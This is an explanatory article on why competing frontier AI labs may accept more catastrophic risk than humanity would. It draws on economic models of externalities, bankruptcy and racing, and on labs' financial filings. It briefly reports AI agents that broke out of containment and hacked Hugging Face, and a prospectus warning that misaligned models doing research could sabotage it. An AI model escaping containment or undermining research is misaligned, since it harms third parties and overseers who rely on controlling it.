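# Frontier AI labs' incentives under competition: bankruptcy, losing to a rival, and leads that become permanent

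## The labs and the three outcomes they fear

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Frontier labs sell access to their models, and several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The labs compete for customers, staff, computing power and investors' money. Economists have long asked whether firms under competitive pressure take risks that the public would refuse. Frontier labs are an unusually stark case because some of their own leaders think the technology could, at worst, kill everyone.

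### What a frontier lab buys and sells

To train a model, a lab runs a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the output is useful. The lab then has to run the finished model for every customer request. Both steps need computing power, which is the largest expense. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026, and more than half went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Staff and research are the other large costs. Researchers' experiments run on chips too, so a lab constantly has to divide its hardware between serving today's customers and developing the next model.

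The labs earn money in a few ways. Individuals subscribe to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Software companies connect their programs to a lab's model and pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Large organisations sign contracts for use across the whole organisation. OpenAI also sells advertising. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions, and City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* puts the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from businesses at around 80%.

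### The competitors in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two large American labs without a parent company to fund them. Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its funding has come mainly from private investors, including $65 billion in a May 2026 round (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It first sold shares to the public in November, raising $81 billion.

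OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still depends on private investors. It reportedly raised $11 billion in early November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026) and has put off any public listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and can fund it from the profits of Google's search advertising and cloud business. Meta funds its AI work similarly, from advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

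Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The two merged early in 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, which Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, credits to computing leases and a newly acquired coding company, Cursor, as well as Grok. Some of those leases go to rivals. Tully lists SpaceX among the companies that supply Anthropic with computing power.

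The leading Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. The most prominent, Hangzhou-based DeepSeek, raised around $15 billion in October 2026 to help it keep up with Western labs, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). The investors included large Chinese technology companies and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a rival valued at $50 billion, hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its e-commerce and cloud businesses.

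Anthropic and OpenAI need money from customers or outside investors, while Google DeepMind has to convince one very profitable parent to keep funding it. The same setback could therefore threaten an independent lab's survival but cost a subsidiary only part of next year's budget.

### Insolvency, defeat and a catastrophe shared by all

Insolvency means that a lab cannot pay what it owes when the payment falls due. A lab can report a loss without being insolvent. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The main danger is that labs reserve computing power years ahead, often under contracts they cannot cancel, while their customers can leave at any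 time, so a lab must still pay these bills if demand falls short. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats this mismatch as central to Anthropic's position.

Defeat means that a rival pulls so far ahead that the lab loses its customers, its best staff or its influence over how the technology develops. Mild versions are common. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, by Nolan's account, and competitors' lower prices may have been the cause. A lab's position can also change quickly. On November 11, The Straits Times described OpenAI as having regained momentum while Anthropic slowed. By December 4, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) was relaying a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue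 had barely changed in two months, largely because its newest model had disappointed. The severe version, in which the loser never gets another chance, has not happened, and whether it could is one of the main disputes in the subject.

Going bankrupt and losing to a rival often happen together, because a lab with a weaker model sells less and finds it harder to raise money. But either can happen without the other. Meta could lose the AI race outright and remain a rich company, and a lab with the best model could still go bankrupt if it had ordered too many chips.

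The catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who never used the product and competitors who had no part in causing it. It might come from people who misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is a personal judgement with no accepted method behind it, but it is a surprising estimate from someone selling the product. It also rules out the explanation that labs press on because nobody in charge has noticed the danger.

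A lab that lets its AI models do more of the research that produces the next models can make insolvency and defeat less likely while making catastrophe more likely. Better models arrive sooner, customers pay for them, and the lab keeps pace with its rivals, but people inside the lab understand and check less of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Nolan notes that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that misaligned models working on its research could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models.

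Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the change the lab faces a 10% chance of insolvency, a 40% chance of defeat and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that only one of these can happen. After the change, the chances are 6%, 25% and 2%, so the lab's total chance of a bad end has dropped from 51% to 33%. If its managers regard all three ends as about equally bad, they will go ahead. That is a strong assumption, because a catastrophe might kill the managers too. People outside the lab lose little when one AI company beats another, so for them the main effect is that the chance of catastrophe has doubled.

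### Externality, prize, hazard, equilibrium and lead

An externality is a harm that falls on others, so the person causing it does not count it. For example, a factory saves money by letting smoke out of its chimney, and its neighbours pay the medical bills. The factory's owner may breathe some of the smoke too, but most of the harm falls on other people. AI has already produced a small example, which Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* recounts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of a group of its AI agents, which broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents. After a true catastrophe, the people harmed might not even be compensated, because Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage.

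The prize is what a lab gains by arriving first rather than second, though people often mistake it for the whole value of winning. If a tennis champion earns $2 million and the losing finalist earns $1 million, the finalists are competing for the $1 million difference. By this measure, the prize in AI has so far been real but limited. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, so the smaller seller still had an enormous business. Arguments for a far larger prize rest on what more capable AI might bring. President Trump assumed the larger prize when he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Mills 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

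A hazard is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1% a year adds up to a chance of about 10% over ten years and about 39% over fifty. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is a total with no time period, so converting it to a yearly hazard requires assuming one. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be roughly 1% to 3% a year. Spread over a century, it would be about a tenth of that, which would change the case for hurrying or waiting.

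An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for the people in it. At a concert where everybody stands, anyone who sits down alone can't see, so everybody keeps standing, although they would all see just as well if they all sat. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies the idea to the labs. In September 2026 several of their leaders called for a slowdown, yet in Martin's view they treat slowing down as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not exploit it. The comparison may not be exact, because the player who presses on alone in a true prisoner's dilemma comes out best, and a lab that caused a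 catastrophe that way would not.

A lab's lead over a rival can be measured in time, as the number of months the rival will need to match what the leader has today, or as the ratio of their capabilities. If progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months grows as a ratio. When capability doubles every year, a lab six months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's capability. When capability doubles every three months, a lab six months ahead has four times its rival's capability.

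### Profit, dominance and the safest pair of hands

Making a profit and beating rivals are separate motives for labs to race, though people often treat them as one. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years and writes that frontier labs must earn a profit on it, "which means outpacing competitors". But profit doesn't always require outpacing competitors, because several firms can profit in the same market. A lab that cared only about profit would settle for second place if it paid well enough. It would also trade with its rivals, as SpaceX does by renting data centres to a competing lab. A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do that.

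Dominance is the wish to be ahead for its own sake, or for the power that being ahead confers. A lab with this motive would give up profit to widen its lead, for example by selling below cost to deprive a competitor of revenue. The motive is hard to detect from outside, because a price cut may equally be an ordinary bid for customers. Outsiders can see, however, who would be free to act on it. Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company through its fundraising and has repeatedly told investors that he is committed to AGI. Such control lets a founder put other goals ahead of shareholders' returns, but outsiders can't tell from it what those goals are.

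The remaining motive is the belief that one's own lab is the safest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a rival with a focus on safety. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a conviction that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually build it. To people who believe this, racing can look like a duty. A lab that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds AGI first, and at 20% if a rival does, will think that winning halves the danger. But every lab can believe it is the safest, and they cannot all be right. The belief is also convenient, since it justifies what labs would do anyway out of ambition and for profit. Some employees seem uneasy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current staff, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking, "Should we stop? Are we the good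 guys?"

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters through a share that carries no right to profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit duty could lead some investors to value the stock less, which would make sense if they expected the company to act on that duty. Mowshowitz is more doubtful that it will. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices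 for safety.

A lab's motive would be clearest in its response to a common rule, meaning a single limit on speed or risk that binds every lab. A lab seeking profit could accept such a rule as long as its earnings held up. One seeking dominance would want a rule that froze the ranking while it was in the lead. A lab that sincerely trusted its own caution should welcome the rule, and should also be ready to let a more careful rival win, which is a much harder test. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will take most steps towards a slower pace only if the whole industry does, which is compatible with all three motives.

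### The two questions

Unified humanity is an imaginary benchmark for judging a lab's choices. It is a single decision-maker who counts every person's gains and losses and has no rival to fear. It would still accept some danger, because AI may bring cures and wealth as well as harm, so a lab's risk-taking alone doesn't show that the lab chooses differently. The 
important measures are the gap between the danger the lab accepts and the danger unified humanity would accept, and how far insolvency, rivalry and each of the motives widen that gap.

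If followers can easily copy a leader, a lab that comes from behind to take first place can be overtaken in the same way by the next follower. For its new lead to last, something has to change at about the time it passes the old leader. Recursive self-improvement is the possible change that the labs themselves take most seriously.

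## Why a lab may accept a danger that humanity as a whole would refuse

Someone can dread human extinction and still have good reason to do something that makes it slightly more likely. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) is an early statement of this argument as applied to AI. It was written mainly by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Grace was answering the comforting thought that almost nobody would want to deploy advanced AI if it really threatened humanity.

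The argument starts from an externality, since nearly everyone who would die is someone other than the person taking the risk. That person also keeps much of the gain, such as money or a better career, and will probably live to enjoy it, because extinction is only a possibility or would come much later. They may also expect others to run the same risk whatever they do, so that by holding back they would give something up without protecting anyone. If all this is true, people will take more risk than is good for humanity, even if they care a good deal about it.

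In one of Grace's examples, someone who needs legal work can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The customer believes the AI has bad motives and that systems like it are gradually taking resources and power away from humanity, and cares about this. But hiring the AI adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900.

The other example is closer to a frontier lab's position. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. They believe that models will threaten humanity's existence at some unknown scale, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model has reached it. They value humanity's future a lot, though not ten times as much as their own career, which would suffer badly if they called off the project. So they have reason to go ahead. Unlike the lawyer's client, this person might cause the disaster alone.

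Grace expects such situations to be common if AI does threaten extinction. People usually care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and many say humanity's long-run survival doesn't matter to them for its own sake. A dangerous system may also be very useful at first. Grace imagines an aggressive coal-mining AI that suits the people running the coal company well until it has enough resources to mine on a destructive scale.

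### When stopping is worth what it costs

Suppose a decision-maker places a value V on humanity's survival and would personally lose C by stopping the project. If the model has a 1% chance of causing extinction, stopping is worthwhile for them only if 1% of V is more than C, so V has to be more than 100 times C. If stopping would end the career of Grace's decision-maker, V is at most about ten times C, so the expected gain from stopping is at most about a tenth of the loss.

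If there is an 80% chance that someone else will run the same risk anyway, stopping prevents the danger only in the remaining 20% of cases. It then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1, so V has to be more than 500 times C to justify stopping. If the chance that someone else goes ahead is 95%, V has to be more than 2,000 times C. The threshold rises even though the decision-maker's values stay the same, because it depends on what they expect their rivals to do. That expectation is partly circular, since the rivals are making the same estimate about them.

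The discount for rivals is sound only when a rival's risk replaces the lab's own. It does in Grace's example, where the danger comes from the model's scale, so a lab's restraint only delays the danger if a rival builds a model of the same size. But suppose the danger comes from careless work, and each lab independently has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. If both go ahead, the chance of extinction is 1.99%, and if one stops, it is 1%. Stopping therefore removes almost a full percentage point of risk, even though the rival continues, and the figure is back to about 100 times. AI could be dangerous in both ways, so a lab that applies the full discount to every danger understates the risk it adds.

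The 80% chance that someone else goes ahead isn't fixed. In *An easy coordination problem*, Grace (2026) questions the common view that agreeing not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. Grace points out that four of the people who seem unable to resist the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If people like these can agree to hold off, each of them can lower that 80%.

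### How much danger unified humanity would accept

A unified humanity would make this calculation differently. It would have no rival, so no one else would take the risk if it declined. It would also count the benefits to customers and patients, which a lab can't fully turn into revenue.

A unified humanity deploys an AI system if everyone's expected well-being is higher with it than without it. Let W₀ be humanity's total well-being without the system, W₁ the total if the system works, and zero the value of extinction. Humanity then accepts any risk of extinction below 1 − W₀/W₁. If AI would make the future a quarter better, for example, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. The cutoff is zero only if AI brings no benefit.

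*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that became a journal article in 2024, weighs AI's economic benefits against its danger to humanity. It begins with a simple case in which AI makes people 10% richer for every year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year ($250,000 against $40,000). A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad for them as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so a planner deciding for everyone would run the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and the planner would switch it off. Jones says these risk figures are made up, but they show how much the decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody can measure.

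How long the planner keeps running the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a planner with this γ runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% total risk of extinction.

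Jones then treats the danger as a single gamble that humanity takes when it adopts the AI, and works out the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the model, even infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7%, because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American's well-being today is 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of money could raise it past 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also eventually close much of that gap. Longer lives have no such ceiling, so the cutoffs rise steeply if AI also cures diseases.

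Jones's planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Giving more weight to the future also lowers the cutoff if AI brings only wealth, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. In one of Jones's cases, it rises above 90%. The model leaves out the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post extending Jones's model, and, after correcting an error in the code, found cases in which a pause is best.

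In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets much higher figures by considering only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the cutoff is 33%.

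These break-even points apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. The answer changes if humanity can wait. About one person in 40 dies in each year of delay, so waiting makes sense only while safety work reduces the danger faster than that. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. By Bostrom's formula, humanity launches in both cases when the risk is down to about 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, humanity waits until it is about 3%.

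Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is built, because researchers can then test it. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause before full deployment, often for some months or a few years. But he leaves future generations out of his calculation, and says that it supports no particular policy by itself, partly because nobody controls the timing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, read Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, and remarks that Dario Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström lives to 65.

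Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is well above Jones's cutoffs of 2% to 5% for an AI that brings only fast growth (with γ at 2 or 3), but below the cutoffs of 26% to 29% for an AI that also halves the death rate. The comparison is rough because Amodei was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in Sharpe, 2025, *What if we just didn't build AGI*), which covers more than extinction. Still, a lab's high estimate of the danger isn't enough to tell whether the lab is doing something humanity would refuse.

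### The objection that lab leaders would die too

Sharpe published that post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It described AI development as a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately think that racing is madness but nobody wants to be the one urging caution. Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI* (2025). Barnett argued that a factory can leave its neighbours to suffer the harm from its waste, but an AI lab's founders and engineers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and their shares would be worthless. Barnett also argued that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach everyone, whichever lab came first. Barnett concluded that a lab acting in its own interest already takes into account much of what matters to society, and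 that labs race because they disagree about the facts.

In Jones's algebra, which Barnett relied on, the size of the population cancels out because everyone gets the same gain and runs the same risk of death. A completely selfish person would therefore make the same choice as a planner choosing for everyone. So the fact that eight billion other people would die isn't enough to make a selfish leader's choice differ from humanity's. A leader who bears a small share of the loss has a distorted incentive only if they get a larger share of the gain.

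If the gain were only money, lab leaders might be too cautious. Jones notes that rich people should be less willing to gamble their lives for higher consumption, because they already live well, and the founders of frontier labs are very rich. Investors, by contrast, have limited liability, so they can't lose more money than they put in, but they too would die if the gamble failed.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, replied to Barnett that the important gains go to whoever is ahead. Some leaders fear what a rival would do with AGI. By Shulman's account, Elon Musk helped found OpenAI largely because he feared Google's leadership having that power. The company's survival is also at stake. A lab whose models are months behind may lose money on every request it serves, while its competitors make margins of 50%. The losing lab's leaders would benefit from a cure for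 cancer as much as anyone, but it wouldn't save their company.

Shulman describes a leader who reasons roughly as follows. If AI wipes out humanity, I die no matter who built it, and my competitors are at least as dangerous as I am. I can only gain the power and security of being first if I move fast. So I should accept a little more danger for a better chance of winning.

Even a leader who gives full weight to their own death may accept the danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose that skipping a round of safety tests adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction and raises a lab's chance of coming first from 50% to 60%. If the leader values coming first a fifth as much as staying alive, the better odds of winning are worth 2% of the value they place on their life, while the added danger takes away only 1%, so they skip the tests. Most other people gain little from one lab winning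 instead of the other, so for them skipping the tests adds danger with almost no benefit.

The rival then makes the same calculation and skips its tests too. Each lab is back to a 50% chance of coming first, and the chance of extinction is two percentage points higher. Shulman argues that each lab compares its own extra risk with the level of risk its competitors have already set, and raises that level for them when it takes the extra risk. If this happens five times, the chance of extinction rises by ten percentage points and neither lab is any closer to winning.

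Even without a race, a leader who cares only about staying alive may accept more risk than humanity would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Such people have less to lose if humanity's distant future never happens, because they won't live to see it.

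Shulman's reply explains why competition pushes labs to accept more danger than they otherwise would, but it doesn't prove that they accept more than humanity would choose. Someone could agree with the whole reply and still think, based on Bostrom's figures, that humanity would want to go about as fast as the labs are going. This defence of the labs' pace is weakest at the end of development. Bostrom's planner often pauses once the system exists, and Shulman believes that most lab leaders who expect to build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing at that stage if they had no rivals. But Bostrom also observes that any lab's lead is now only a few months, so a lab that paused alone could do so only briefly before its rivals caught up.

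### What a board certain of doom would do

*The board of Alphabet would stop DeepMind to save the world* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that labs are less trapped than this suggests. In its hypothetical scenario, Google DeepMind is preparing the training run that it expects to produce AGI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, convinces the board of Alphabet, its parent company, that the run would almost certainly kill everyone, including the directors. The board then drops out of the race, whatever its competitors do.

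This seems right, because the prize is worth nothing to people who won't survive to collect it. But we can infer little from it about smaller risks. Suppose a leader values humanity's survival, including their own, at ten times the prize. If no one else would run the risk, this leader should refuse any chance of extinction above about 9%. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will run the same risk anyway, the leader should accept anything up to 33%, and if that chance is 99%, anything up to 91%. The leader should still refuse near-certain extinction in all of these cases. But they should accept Amodei's 10% to 25% if a rival is at least 80% likely to run the same risk, even though they would refuse it if no one else would.

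The post presents the argument as unfinished research and expresses doubt that any board will ever see the consequences so clearly. AGI would be unprecedented, so nobody will have tested the models a board uses to estimate the danger. As a remedy, the post proposes better information for directors and investors.

If a lab's leaders would stop if given the same estimate of the danger that a unified humanity would use, they had the facts wrong, and better information would help. If they would still go ahead, they have an incentive that humanity lacks. More evidence won't remove that incentive, though a common rule might, so whether labs ask for such a rule is a useful test of which problem they have. Some apparent incentives may also be mistakes. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing isn't in the racers' own interest, because those who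 favour it underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

Differences in belief can also do harm even when no prize is at stake. Three labs might each refuse any risk above 5%, but estimate the risk of the same system at 2%, 10% and 30%. A unified humanity that averaged these estimates would put the risk at 14% and refuse it. If each lab decides for itself, the lab with the 2% estimate deploys the system. The least worried lab thus decides for everyone, which spares the world needless caution if its estimate is right but exposes everyone to more danger than it expected if the estimate is too low. Competition makes this worse because, as Shulman notes, the least concerned lab raises the level of danger against which all the others judge their own.

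## Bankruptcy: how a lab short of money weighs risk

Even a lab with no rivals could have a reason to accept too much danger, because its owners have limited liability. If the company fails, nobody can make them pay its remaining debts. This lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, but once a company has lost everything its owners put in, any further loss falls on lenders, suppliers or the victims of an accident. Limited liability therefore limits what a lab's owners can lose in a bankruptcy or a disaster, unless the disaster is human extinction, which would kill them too.

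### A risky launch that pays only the owners

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) describes how debt can lead a company's owner to take more risk. Suppose an owner borrows money, then chooses between two projects with the same average return, one much riskier than the other. The owner keeps everything above the debt if the risky project succeeds, but the lender bears most of the loss if it fails. The owner therefore prefers the risky project, and may do so even when its average return is lower. Economists call this risk-shifting. Lenders expect it, so they charge more interest or write conditions into the loan.

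Owners are most tempted to gamble when their company is close to bankruptcy, because they have almost nothing left to lose. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The usual example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s. Many owed more than they owned after interest rates rose, but the government insured their deposits, so savers had no reason to take their money out. Some associations then bet that money on speculative property. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion, although fraud and bad luck also contributed to the losses.

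In an invented example of the same bet, a lab owes $10 billion, due in a year, and has no spare cash. If it launches nothing, the company will be worth $4 billion, all of which goes to its creditors. If it launches a new model after full safety tests, the company will be worth $11 billion. If it launches the model immediately, ahead of a competitor, there is a 30% chance that the company will be worth $20 billion and a 70% chance that the model goes badly wrong, which leaves the company worth $2 billion and does $5 billion of harm to outsiders. The table shows the average result for each group, in billions of dollars.

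| | Owners | Creditors | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Launch after tests | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Launch at once | 3 | 4.4 | −3.5 | 3.9 |

Skipping the tests triples the owners' expected payoff, although for everyone together it is slightly worse than launching nothing. If the same lab had an extra $30 billion in cash, its owners would choose to test first, because they would have to pay the creditors and the victims in full. The tested launch would be worth $31 billion to them and the immediate launch $23.9 billion. The owners are equally selfish in both cases, so only the shortage of money explains the difference.

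### Damages that nobody can collect

A company without debts can also have this problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell studied people and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. A court can order them to pay, but it can't collect money they don't have.

Suppose a company with $100 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can't pay more than it owns. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of an accident would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the company's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, so the company turns it down. Shavell found that such firms take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.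 They also have little reason to buy insurance, because it would cover damages they would never pay.

By this reasoning, a rich company should be more careful than a poor one, but only about accidents it could pay for. Alphabet could survive a $50 billion bill that would destroy a start-up. No company could pay for the deaths of most of humanity, and no one could sue after human extinction.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics that followed Shavell's paper and applies it to frontier AI. One complication is that money a company spends on safety is money it might otherwise have lost in court, which makes safety cheaper for a firm that expects to go bankrupt. Shavell pointed out that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it does little to prevent rare catastrophes.

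A bankrupt company also loses all the profits it would have made later, so its owners want it to survive. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the effect of this on the company's care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If the main threat is the cost of an accident, the company may take even more care than the public would want. If the main threat is poor sales, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, and the company takes even less care than Shavell's argument predicts. The model assumes that safety doesn't attract customers, which is reasonable for a factory controlling its pollution but less so for a company selling a chatbot. It also assumes that middling profits are the most likely outcome. If a company instead stakes everything on one big launch, its care varies less regularly with its wealth.

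### Airlines, workplaces and oil wells

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with lower operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) tended to have more accidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after sudden drops in cash flow, and fell when extra cash came in. The changes in cash flow make it more likely that money affected injury rates, rather than bad management making companies both poorer and more dangerous.

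These findings don't show that anyone was gambling. As Trout notes, they fit the survival motive, but also the simpler explanation that companies without money can't buy new equipment or pay for maintenance.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) comes closer to testing the judgment-proof problem itself. It examined a rule that required Texan oil and gas producers to put up financial security in advance, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs by going bankrupt. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their output moved to larger companies that already had better records.

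There is also evidence against gambling for resurrection. Erik Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that oil and gas companies took less investment risk as they approached financial distress. The reduction was largest among companies with bank loans or debts due soon, whose lenders were well placed to restrain them. Depositors at the savings and loans didn't need to care how much risk those institutions took. It is unclear whether a troubled AI lab would be more like the oil and gas companies or the savings and loans. Its largest creditors might be the companies that supply its computing power, and they would want the lab to earn enough to pay them, whether or not its models were safe.

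A frontier lab short of money may also be unable to train the most dangerous kind of model at all, whereas a struggling airline can keep flying the same planes with less maintenance. Airline crashes kill the airline's own customers, and other travelers can respond by choosing another carrier. The airline evidence applies best to work that a lab can cut without customers noticing, such as testing for rare failures, monitoring its own AI agents and protecting its models from theft. Nobody can yet repeat Rose's study with AI labs, because there are only a handful of them and no catastrophes to count.

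### How long the money would last

The best evidence on any independent lab's finances comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

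Anthropic isn't in distress. Nolan puts its operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion, so the $146.6 billion it had available in September would have covered about two years of expenses at that rate with no revenue. But Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $121 billion of that goes to the cloud business of Google, which also competes with Anthropic.

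Renting computing power short-term costs much more than renting it on a long-term contract, but a lab can stop when demand falls. Long-term contracts are much like the debt in Jensen and Meckling's argument, because the lab owes the payments however well it is doing.

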